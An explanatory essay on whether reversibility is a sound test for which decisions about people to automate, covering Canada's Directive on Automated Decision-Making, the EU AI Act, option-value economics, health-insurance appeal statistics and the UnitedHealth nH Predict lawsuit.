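# Is reversibility a sound criterion for deciding which decisions to hand to AI?

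## What makes a decision reversible?

Government agencies, banks and employers leave many decisions about individual people to software, such as how much benefit to pay, whether to lend and which account to freeze. A common way to choose which decisions the software may make alone, and which a person should check first, is by how much is at stake and whether the decision can be reversed. Under the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, a decision that could seriously harm someone needs more scrutiny than one with a "short term impact that is more easily reversible". *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a similar division for banks, in which the system takes reversible, low-stakes actions alone and a person approves anything above a set threshold. Canada's federal government uses reversibility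 to help define the impact levels it assigns to its automated systems.

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes. It is still automated if an official passes it on, unless the official is able to weigh the case and does so. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes this view in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under that guidance, a manager who reviews clocking-in data before warning a late employee has made the decision, whereas a token sign-off leaves it automated. The Ombudsman counts even a program that calculates a payment rate from a formula in legislation, while the ICO would leave out some systems that only apply a rule a human has already fixed. The Ombudsman's wider definition is more useful, because a plain formula can go wrong for thousands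 of people as easily as a machine-learning model can.

### From error to repair

Suppose a part-time cleaner receives a fortnightly benefit. Her employer changes its trading name, so the tax office's record no longer matches the benefit agency's. As a result, the agency's software counts one wage twice and cuts each payment by 40 dollars. Nobody at the agency has looked at the decision. The law lets her object, but five things have to happen before she is back where she was.

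She has to notice the missing forty dollars, which she could overlook when her shifts and payments keep changing. If no letter comes, she may never learn that a decision was made. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations to the US government, calls notice "an essential prerequisite" of contesting anything. This includes notice that an automated process played a part.

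She has to understand enough to object. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. Suppose the agency writes that her payment would have been 40 dollars higher had her income been 80 dollars lower. This is a counterfactual explanation, which names a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. It may be true, and it would help her plan for the next decision, which Huang and Grote call recourse. But to contest the decision already made, she needs to know that the software counted a wage twice, and Huang and Grote find counterfactual explanations an inefficient way to detect errors in data.

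She has to contest the decision by formally asking the agency or a tribunal to change it, through an objection, review or appeal. She may decide that 40 dollars isn't worth the trouble. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists cost, time and ignorance of one's legal rights among the things that stop people when a court is the only route.

Reversing a decision requires someone to overturn it. The first step is usually internal review, in which the body that made the decision looks at it again. Merits review may follow, in which an independent tribunal decides the case afresh on the facts and the law. The Administrative Review Council then advised Australia's Attorney-General on such questions, and its *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) describes the reviewer as "stepping into the shoes" of the original decision-maker. Australia's Administrative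 Review Tribunal has conducted merits review of federal decisions since October 2024, in some cases only after an internal review.

Finally, the agency has to put her back where she was. It can restore the old rate and pay the arrears, but if the missing money made her late with the rent and the landlord charged a fee, the arrears don't cover it. Covering the fee takes redress, meaning whatever a wronged person gets beyond having the decision cancelled, such as interest, compensation or an apology.

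This last problem would be smaller if the appeal had suspensive effect, meaning that the authority may not enforce the decision until the dispute is over. The cleaner would then keep her full payment while she appealed. Many appeals don't have this effect. *Suspensive effect of an appeal* (2023), from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), reports a Polish ruling of February 2022 that an asylum seeker whose claim is declared inadmissible has no right to have that decision suspended during an appeal.

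### One word, several properties

People who call a decision reversible may mean that someone can cancel it, that someone can undo its effects, or that someone will do so. For example, the agency can cancel the cleaner's cut with a few keystrokes, but whether it can undo the effects depends on what she went without while she waited, and whether anyone will undo them depends mostly on her. The narrow sense, that somebody with authority can cancel the decision later, is the easiest to apply consistently. Whether someone can undo the effects, and how likely they are to do so, are separate questions that need their own evidence.

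Official documents differ on what has to be reversible. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, tells organisations in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* to consider how reversible the harm is when they set the level of human involvement. IMDA, another Singaporean regulator, tells organisations that use AI agents to consider how reversible the agent's actions are. A benefit cut could be reversible even if the harm it causes is not. *Article 7* of the EU AI Act, which covers additions to the high-risk list, is stricter than either. Under it, an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible.

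The U.S. Supreme Court faced the same difficulty long before AI. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it ruled that New York could not stop someone's welfare payments before holding a hearing. People who won their hearings could get back pay, but a wrongful cut could deprive them of "the very means by which to live" while they waited. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a majority allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, reasoning that these benefits do not depend on financial need, that other public support might fill the gap, and that a worker who won would get full back payment. The majority conceded that the wait for a decision after a hearing exceeded a year. Everyone in the case agreed that the government could cancel its decision, but according to Justice Brennan's dissent, the wait had apparently already harmed the family of George Eldridge, who brought the case.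 They lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and parents and children slept in one bed.

Rules mostly guarantee a right to appeal a decision, not that anyone will use it. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), for instance, an organisation must let people obtain a human review of an automated decision, but the review happens when the person asks, and the organisation's own spot checks do not count towards the duty. The safeguard can therefore exist and have no effect in a given case. In *Goldberg*, New York City's welfare commissioner even counted it as an advantage that most people accepted a termination without challenge, because the city avoided many hearings by cutting payments first and holding hearings later. When fewer people appeal, the city avoids more hearings, but appeals also protect fewer people.

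"Low-stakes" is similarly ambiguous. It normally refers to the harm a wrong decision does to one person, and the body that wants to automate usually judges this itself. Forty dollars a fortnight is 1,040 dollars a year, which may seem small to an official but not to a part-time cleaner. The ICO warns that a decision with little impact on most people can be significant for some, and advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone if they can't confidently tell the two groups apart.

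Low stakes for one person also don't imply low stakes in total. If the software double-counts the cleaner's wage because the employer changed its name, it will do the same to everyone else whose employer changed its name. Errors that share a cause like this are called correlated errors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cautions that one fault in an automated system could produce a very large number of wrong decisions, which can take a great deal of time and money to fix.

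A small, short-lived decision looks safe to automate because someone can reverse it, yet being small and short-lived are also recognised reasons for offering no independent review. The Administrative Review Council accepted that a decision might matter too little to justify the cost of merits review, such as a refusal to waive a filing fee of 150 dollars. It also accepted that review may be pointless if a decision's effect is over before a tribunal could hear the case. The Council urged care with both exceptions. Tribunals can order a stay, which holds a decision back until they rule, and merits review also improves later decisions.

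### How much error appeals remove

The path from error to repair gives a simple formula for correction through appeals:

share of wrong decisions undone = share noticed × share of those contested × share of those overturned

"Noticed" here means that the person saw the decision and understood enough to object. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people with a wrong decision notice it, 25% of those contest it, and reviewers overturn 80% of the wrong decisions that reach them. Appeals then undo 12% of the wrong decisions, and perfect reviewers would raise that only to 15%. Because the shares multiply, the result can never exceed the smallest of them, so better reviewing cannot make up for people who never appeal.

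Published statistics rarely supply these shares directly. A contestation rate is normally the share of all decisions, or of all adverse ones, that people contest, and an overturn rate is the share of contested decisions that a reviewer changes in the person's favour. Both include decisions that were right in the first place. The choice of base matters a lot, as Eldridge's case shows. Reviewers had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that people appealed after a first reconsideration. The reversal rate was 12.2% of all terminations, or 3.3% without the reversals at the reconsideration stage, which was fairly quick. The U.S. Supreme Court treated the 12.2% as the overall rate of error, but that figure counts a wrong termination as correct if nobody contested it. It can also overstate error, as the majority pointed out, because people could submit new evidence at any stage, so a reversal did not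 always mean that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available.

The formula leaves out errors that the agency finds itself. If a programmer spots the double-counted wages, the agency can repay everyone affected, including people who never complained. The correction rate, which is the share of all wrong decisions eventually put right by any route, can therefore be far higher than the formula suggests, but it need not be. The Commonwealth Ombudsman complains in *Learning from merits review* that agencies sometimes treat a tribunal's ruling as if it concerned only the case in front of it. One person's win then corrects one decision but leaves the fault in the system.

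The formula also does not measure losses that occur before a decision is reversed. A payment restored after fourteen months counts as one reversed decision, the same as a payment restored after a day.

### The claim under test

The rule deserves a fair statement, so here is the strongest plain version. *An organisation may let software decide about a person, with no human check beforehand, if a wrong decision would cost that person little and the person can have it reversed, because the mistakes that follow will then cost less, all told, than checking every decision in advance.*

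*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the automation of software development and security, calls reversibility the most important single criterion because it "converts an error into a cost", which an organisation can budget for. *Metis AI* (2026) recounts an older economic argument from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that under uncertainty it is worth something to keep the ability to act differently once new information comes in, an ability that an irreversible decision gives up.

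Stated this way, the claim allows some errors to go uncorrected. Its defenders can accept that some people will permanently lose 40 dollars, as long as the total stays modest. They can also point out that human officials make mistakes, so a wrong decision by software counts against automation only to the extent that a person would have avoided it or caught it sooner.

The claim would gain support if, in systems that passed the test, most wrong decisions were corrected within weeks, on appeal or by the agency itself, with the money repaid and little lasting damage. The strongest evidence against it would be systems that an agency could honestly have classed as reversible and low-stakes, with a working right of appeal, but whose errors still went on for years or did harm that repayment couldn't undo. A scandal in which officials ignored the test would be much weaker evidence against the claim,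 since any rule fails if it isn't applied.

There may be few appeals because the software is accurate, or because people like the cleaner haven't noticed that it is cutting their payments. Agencies may be tempted to cite the low number as reassurance, but someone has to recalculate a sample of the uncontested decisions by hand to find out which explanation is right.

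## Who uses reversibility to decide what to automate, and why?

Canada's federal government applies the rule through a scored questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, requires departments to complete it before using software to make or support decisions about people or businesses. The answers place the system on one of four impact levels, and the level determines whether a human has to make the final decision, how many outside experts review the system and who must approve it.

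Some systems are exempt from this scoring. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the agency's founding law, and any system that only automates a calculation or applies clear legal criteria. A program that calculated the cleaner's payment from a formula in the regulations could therefore be exempt. Software that matched her tax and benefit records for an official to review would still have to be scored, even if the official made the final decision.

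### Canada's four levels

The 2023 version of the directive defines every level partly by reversibility and duration. The table combines those definitions and the main 2023 requirements with the score bands of the current questionnaire.

| Level | Typical impact | Share of maximum score | Final decision | Peer review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | little or none, reversible and brief | 0–25% | software may decide alone | none | no special approval |
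| II | moderate, likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% | software may decide alone | at least one expert | no special approval |
| III | high, can be difficult to reverse, ongoing | 51–75% | a human | at least one expert | the department's top official |
| IV | very high, irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | a human | at least two experts | the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The directive's most important boundary is between level II ("likely reversible") and level III ("difficult to reverse"). A human must make the final decision from level III up, while decisions at lower levels can go out without anyone reviewing the case.

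Peer reviewers can come from government, universities, non-governmental organisations or contractors, and the department must publish their review or a plain-language summary of it. They examine the system before it is used, so their review may catch a faulty rule, but it does not help a person whose case the software later gets wrong.

That person depends on recourse, which is the same at every level. The department has to offer whatever ways of challenging the decision already exist, so the directive creates no new right of appeal. But someone who is refused a benefit or service gets an explanation of that particular decision only from level II upwards. At level I, the 2023 text required only a published explanation of common results, and did not require advance notice that software was involved. People affected by a level I system therefore got the least help in spotting a mistake, even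 though nobody else had to check their cases.

### How answers become a level

Departments work out the level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 edition has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and the level depends on the percentage of those points a system scores. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, data quality and the recourse process. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score.

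The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes the question "Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible?" A department picks one of four answers, from reversible to irreversible. It then estimates how long the impacts could last, from brief to perpetual, and explains its choice. Taken literally, the question is about the decision's impacts, so a department can't answer "reversible" just because an official can restore a payment.

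However, this is one question out of 65. Suppose the worst answer adds four points more than the best. (This figure is invented, but the twenty questions on impact are worth only 2.6 points each on average.) Changing the answer from "reversible" to "irreversible" would then raise the score by 2.4 percentage points, which would change the system's level only if its score was already close to a boundary.

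The questions on impact, including those on rights, health and money, are worth a total of 52 points, or 31% of the maximum. A system with the worst possible answer to all of them, and no points for anything else, would be placed at level II, where software may decide alone. A real system would also get points from other questions, such as those on data, which are worth up to 55. But the score measures how risky the whole project looks, so a decision with irreversible effects need not be placed at the level whose definition contains the word "irreversible".

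The deduction for mitigation can matter more than reversibility. A system with 98 risk points scores 58%, which puts it at level III. The 15% deduction lowers it to 83.3 points, or 49%, which puts it at level II, so the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision.

Departments also score lower when they don't know the answer to a question, because they are supposed to select the option with the lowest score. For reversibility, that is presumably "reversible". An agency that has never looked into what happens to people after it wrongly cuts their payments could therefore get the same score as one that has looked and found no lasting harm. Later updates could correct this, since departments complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before the system goes live, then review it on a schedule. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems with many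 clients or high volumes.

### What the latest amendments changed

The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments made systems and their impacts more transparent, strengthened the accountability of senior officials and improved testing and monitoring. The questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* also grew. An older edition had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation.

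Reversibility has also become less central to the official description of the levels. The older edition distinguished the levels by reversibility and expected duration. In the current edition, levels "also vary" with duration, reversibility, the context in which the system operates, and the risk its data pose. The newer description is more accurate, since the score had always counted many other things.

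The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for consultation, proposed narrowing level I from "reversible" impacts to "easily reversible" ones. Software could still decide alone at levels I and II, but humans would take part in quality assurance and could override the software, and a senior official would have to approve the system. People would get notice at level I too. At levels III and IV, a human would still make the final decision and would have to review the software's output for accuracy and appropriateness.

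Two other proposals in the draft concern whether mistakes get corrected. Departments would have to make sure recourse is "timely, effective, and easy to access". They would also have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where a human overrode the software, and use them to find and fix problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) presents this record-keeping as a protection for people with disabilities, but it would help anyone whose complaint reveals a fault that affects others. The government's summary of the amendments it adopted is much shorter than the draft and does not mention recourse. The current instructions for the questionnaire treat recourse as a basic requirement at every level, while the requirements for human involvement and peer review still increase with the level.

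There is less evidence on how strictly departments follow the directive. About three years after it took effect, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies found five published assessments and no disciplinary action by the Secretariat, as they report in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. However, the directive applied only to systems from April 2020 onwards, and the pandemic had diverted many departments.

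### The European Union's version

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, refers to reversibility in several provisions. Two of them, Articles 7 and 60, use it quite differently from Canada's directive. Article 7 lets the European Commission add new uses to the list of high-risk AI systems, whose providers and users have extra legal duties. Article 7(2) lists eleven factors the Commission must weigh, including how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical means available. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

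Because of this exclusion, reversibility can rarely be used to keep a system off the list. The Commission can add a use only if it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights comparable to the risks of uses already listed, and the exclusion prevents anyone from arguing that those harms are easy to reverse. Article 7(2) also treats redress as a separate factor, along with whether people can realistically opt out and whether they are in a weak position relative to the organisation using the system. A good appeals process could therefore count in a system's favour even if it doesn't undo the harm.

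Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems on real people before the systems reach the market. Under Article 60(4)(k), a company may run such a test only if people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. Among the many other conditions, participants must generally have given informed consent, qualified people must oversee the test, and it may last no more than six months, extendable once by another six.

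Canada's directive allows less human involvement when impacts are reversible. Article 60 of the EU AI Act, which covers real-world trials of AI systems, requires reversibility on top of human oversight. The European test is much easier to defend as a safeguard because participants know they are in a trial and somebody has the job of watching for mistakes. An ordinary benefit recipient may have neither advantage.

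### The value of being able to turn back

The formal argument for reversibility comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Development is permanent, but a planner who leaves the land alone can still build on it next year. Leaving it alone therefore has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected benefits misses, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), Claude Henry reached the closely related result that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often.

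The same reasoning favours trying things that one can stop. Suppose an agency is considering new software for a period of two years, with invented figures:

- There is a 50% chance that the software is good and saves 10 million dollars a year.
- There is a 50% chance that it is bad and costs 12 million dollars a year in mistakes and repairs.

On average, the software loses 1 million dollars a year. If the agency has to commit to both years, it should say no, because it can expect to lose 2 million.

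Now suppose the agency can go back to human officials after the first year, when it will know whether the software is good. It still expects to lose 1 million dollars in the first year. In the second year it keeps the software only if it is good, which is worth 5 million on average (half of 10 million), so the expected total is now a gain of 4 million. The software is as likely to be bad as before, but being able to go back is worth 6 million and makes the trial worthwhile.

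Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, gave managers a simpler version in his 2015 letter to shareholders. He called irreversible decisions one-way doors and said they call for slow, careful deliberation. Most decisions are reversible, or two-way doors, and he thought individuals or small groups should make them quickly. He complained that large organisations tend to use the slow process for both, which makes them sluggish and too reluctant to experiment. Some guidance for AI agents now makes a similar distinction between reversible and irreversible actions.

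### Scarce attention and faster answers

Defenders of the rule also argue that requiring a human to check every decision may protect people less in the most serious cases, because it leaves officials less time for each of them. An office might have 2,000 hours of officials' time a month and 40,000 decisions to make, including 1,000 that could make somebody lose their home. Officials who checked every case equally would have three minutes for each, but if software handled the other 39,000 alone, they would have two hours for each serious case.

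Three-minute checks may not be worth much. Bitar and colleagues warn that automation bias, the tendency to treat a computer's output as objective, can undermine human review even in high-impact cases. An official who approves one correct-looking result after another can easily stop reading them. On this view, it is better to have fewer human checks and take them seriously.

Speed is another reason to automate. The Government of Canada's questionnaire lists clearing a backlog first among the reasons for automating, and departments can also report that they could not deliver the service in time without the system. Comparisons of error rates tend to leave out the harm of waiting. If officials take eight weeks to approve a benefit that software could approve in a minute, every eligible applicant goes without the money for eight weeks, including those whose cases the officials get right. Ending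 that delay could justify a few reversible mistakes, as long as the people who suffer the mistakes get them fixed.

### Humans only on appeal

I. Glenn Cohen, Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues (2023) built a general design from this idea in *How AI Can Learn from the Law*. In their proposal, software makes the first decision, and a human expert reviews the case only if someone appeals. They modeled it on the court system, where higher courts re-examine a limited number of lower-court decisions. Most of their examples are medical, including organ allocation, fertility care and hospital readmission.

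Cohen and colleagues argue that a human expert can add clinical, moral or legal reasoning that the software cannot, and can consider facts about the case that are hard to quantify. The software handles most of the work, and the expert corrects its errors in disputed cases. The British right to a human review on request already works somewhat like this.

This division of labour works only if appeals remain a small share of decisions, because otherwise most of the saving disappears. The reviewer also needs enough expertise to disagree with the software and access to information it didn't have, because a reviewer who sees only the same data will tend to repeat the same mistake. Appeals also have to come in time. A surgeon can't move a transplanted kidney to the patient who should have received it, so an appeal about organ allocation has to happen before the operation or concern the patient's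 place in the queue for a later organ.

The comparison with courts also has a weak point. Higher courts can reasonably hear only a few cases partly because the parties have already had a hearing before the first judge, often with lawyers, and have received a judgment with reasons. Someone who gets a decision from software may have had no hearing, so an appeal would have to serve as both the first hearing and the review.

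### Somebody has to notice

All of these arguments assume that someone detects a wrong decision and acts on it. In the software trial, the agency was certain to know after a year whether the software was good. Suppose instead that, if the software is bad, the agency finds out with probability *q*, and otherwise keeps using it for the second year. In millions of dollars, its expected result over the two years is then:

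expected result = −2 + 6*q*

If the agency is sure to find out (*q* = 1), it gets the same 4 million as before. If it never finds out (*q* = 0), it loses 2 million, as it would if it had committed to both years from the start. It breaks even when *q* is one third. The agency could stop after the first year in every case, but the value of that option depends on how likely the agency is to learn that it should stop.

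In his letter for 2016, Bezos recommended deciding with about 70% of the information one would like to have, but added that this requires being good at recognising and correcting bad decisions. A company has a strong reason to learn that skill, since its own bad decisions usually cost it money.

An agency that makes decisions about other people may not get such a signal. When its software double-counts the cleaner's wage, she loses 40 dollars a fortnight, which appears in the agency's accounts as a saving. Unless the agency checks its own decisions, its chance of discovering the fault depends largely on whether people like her complain.

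## How often do people contest automated decisions?

US health insurance has useful data on how often people contest decisions, because federal rules require many insurers to report refusals and appeals. In 2024, people appealed about one in nine refusals of advance approval in private Medicare plans, and about one in 320 refusals to pay bills under plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal website where people without job-based coverage can buy insurance. Neither figure measures how often the insurers were wrong.

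### Appeals against American health insurers

The HealthCare.gov figures come from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. They cover claims, which are bills sent to the insurer after treatment. Insurers denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their own networks, or about 85 million claims. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, although its totals give 63%. With either figure, appeals reversed about one in every 900 denials.

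People in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's own Medicare plan for older and disabled Americans, appeal much more often. Their insurers usually require prior authorisation, or approval in advance, for expensive services. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. People appealed 11.5% of those denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

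Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation for only a few services. The latest comparable appeal figures are for the 2022 fiscal year. The table compares all three, using KFF's data.

| Type of decision | Year | Denials | Contestation rate | Overturn rate | Share of all denials overturned | How far automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov claims, in-network | 2024 | about 85 million | at least 0.3% | 34–37% | 0.1% | insurers use automated systems, share of denials unknown |
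| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation | 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | insurers make some use of AI, share of denials unknown |
| Traditional Medicare prior authorisation | 2022 | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | unknown |

The gap in the last column is serious because none of the counts separates denials by software from denials by people. KFF describes insurers' automated claims systems as "largely unknown to the public". The rate at which people contest automated denials could be higher or lower than any figure in the table.

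The HealthCare.gov rate also makes people look more passive than they are. Insurers gave administrative reasons for 25% of denials, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, and a rejected duplicate doesn't need an appeal. A doctor's office can also send in a new claim instead of appealing, and the old one still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the new one. In a 2023 KFF survey, one in ten insured adults who had experienced a problem with their insurance said they had filed a formal appeal. This can be far above the 0.3% HealthCare.gov rate without contradicting it, because the survey measured a share of people rather than claims and covered every kind of insurance problem.

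Contestation rates don't predict overturn rates well. In traditional Medicare, people appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and supplies, but won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of ambulance transport denials and won 26.3% of those appeals. This would make sense if only people with strong cases appeal when appeals are rare. But among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, KFF found that Kaiser had both the lowest contestation rate (1.6%) and the lowest overturn rate (51.0%). Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors and insurance staff may disagree less.

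### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Figures of this kind became widely known through a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs say the program compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million.

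Patients and the estates of deceased patients are suing UnitedHealth in a federal case that began in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care. It also alleges that the company knew the program had a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies all of this.

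Neither number measures what it appears to measure. The 0.2% comes from an earlier KFF analysis of 2021 HealthCare.gov claims, but the plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage. Medicare Advantage members appealed 7.5% of prior authorisation denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024. Even those rates may not apply to nH Predict, because the complaint also covers decisions to end care that has already begun.

The complaint alleges that insurers or judges reverse over 90% of denials. It makes this claim "upon information and belief", a phrase American lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the 90% is a share of the denials that patients challenged. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry and broadly sympathetic to the suit. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence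 about the software, because Medicare Advantage insurers together have lost more than 80% of prior authorisation appeals in every year since 2019. Centene, another large insurer, lost 95.5% in 2024.

The court has not yet decided whether the central allegations are true. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. These claims rest on plan documents which told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first round of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" for the named plaintiffs (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial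 Scheduling Order*, 2025).

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal material, including all documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict and the names of staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). These records could eventually show how often the program's estimate decided the outcome.

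The plaintiffs still need the court's permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for it and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, since the court discussed further extensions in September. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, contains no ruling on the class or on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

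Whether these denials were automated decisions depends on how free staff were to depart from the estimates. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation by the news outlet STAT, which reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth has described the tool as only a guide.

Two other large insurers face similar suits. Potter reports that Humana, which also used naviHealth, is defending a case on nearly identical facts, and that plaintiffs accuse Cigna of using a system that let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. In the Humana case, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) schedules the two sides to finish their arguments about the class on 22 December 2026.

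The lead plaintiff's case also shows that contesting a decision does not always help in time. Gene Lokken was 91 and had broken a leg and an ankle. Potter writes that the plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. UnitedHealth Group agrees that people filed appeals on Lokken's behalf and that it did not cover the care after the denial.

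### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions against people. Ten people appeal, five of them win, and nobody reviews the other 990 decisions. If the reviewers are always right, the five overturned decisions were wrong and the five upheld ones were correct.

If all 990 were correct, there were five wrong decisions in total, or 0.5%. If all 990 were wrong, there were 995, or 99.5%. The appeal figures fit both of these and everything in between:

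lowest possible error rate = overturned ÷ all decisions = 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5%

highest possible error rate = (overturned + uncontested) ÷ all decisions = 995 ÷ 1,000 = 99.5%

The two figures differ by 99 percentage points, the share of decisions that nobody contested, so reviewing the ten appeals more carefully would not narrow the gap. Real data also give wide ranges. Under the same assumption, between 9.3% and 97.8% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 were wrong. For HealthCare.gov claims, the range is about 0.1% to 99.8%.

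An agency that looked at this example might say that only ten people in 1,000 complained, so there can't be many mistakes. Someone who distrusts the agency might reply that half of the appeals succeeded, so half of all the decisions must be wrong. Both are guessing about who appeals. Here are four situations that would produce exactly the same published statistics:

| Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions appealed | Correct decisions appealed | True error rate |
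|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 995 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 5 of 100 | 5 of 900 | 10% |
| 500 | 5 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 50% |
| 995 | 5 of 995 | 5 of 5 | 99.5% |

The agency's inference depends on everyone with a wrong decision appealing (first row), while the critic's depends on people appealing at the same rate whether the decision was wrong or correct (third row). The critic's assumption isn't very plausible, because someone who can see that the agency has counted a wage twice has a better reason to appeal than someone who merely dislikes the result. In the second row, people with wrong decisions are nine times as likely to appeal as people with correct ones, and the error rate is 10%.

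More generally, let *v* be the overturn rate and let *r* be how many times likelier people are to appeal a wrong decision than a correct one. Then:

true error rate = *v* ÷ (*v* + *r*(1 − *v*))

With an overturn rate of 50%, this is 1 ÷ (1 + *r*). Nobody can calculate *r* from the appeal statistics, because that requires knowing how many of the uncontested decisions were wrong. It could even be below one, for example if people whose care was wrongly ended were too ill to appeal, while people who received correct decisions had the time and energy to argue.

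Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, but the overturn rate stayed above 80%. If nearly everyone with a winnable case had already been appealing in 2019, most of the extra appeals should have failed and lowered the overturn rate. So many winnable denials probably went uncontested in 2019, and many may still. This evidence is weak because insurers also changed which services needed approval, and the denials of 2024 may have been less justified than those of 2019.

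The assumption that reviewers are always right is also doubtful. KFF notes that an appeal may succeed only because the first request lacked the necessary documents, so the bottom of the range could be lower. Upheld denials can also be wrong. KFF cites research on four states in which independent reviewers overturned almost half of the denials they reviewed. HealthCare.gov customers appealed only about 4% of upheld denials to an independent reviewer.

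Appeal statistics are still useful for detecting faults. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may indicate flaws that require redesigning the system or even shutting it down. A sudden rise after a software update would be a good reason to look for a fault.

### Checking the decisions nobody contested

Checking even a small random sample of the uncontested decisions greatly narrows the range of possible error rates. Suppose the agency in the example picks 100 of the 990 at random, has somebody competent decide those cases again and finds that ten were wrong. The best estimate is then that 99 of the 990 were wrong. Adding the five overturned on appeal gives 104 wrong decisions, or 10.4%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate probably lies between about 5% and 18%, a range of about 13 percentage points instead of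 99.

Appeals corrected five of an estimated 104 wrong decisions in the sample, a correction rate of about 5%, far below the overturn rate of 50%.

Checkers who know the original result may be inclined to agree with it, so it is better to hide it from them. They also need to look outside the file. In the case of the cleaner whose wage was counted twice, a checker who redid the sum from the same two records would get the same wrong answer. Somebody would have to ask her or her employer how many jobs she had.

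Reviewing an insurer's policies is no substitute for checking how it applies them, because an insurer can apply sound policies wrongly to many patients. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that an internal review at UnitedHealth found minor problems in how the company develops its medical policies but did not examine how it applies them.

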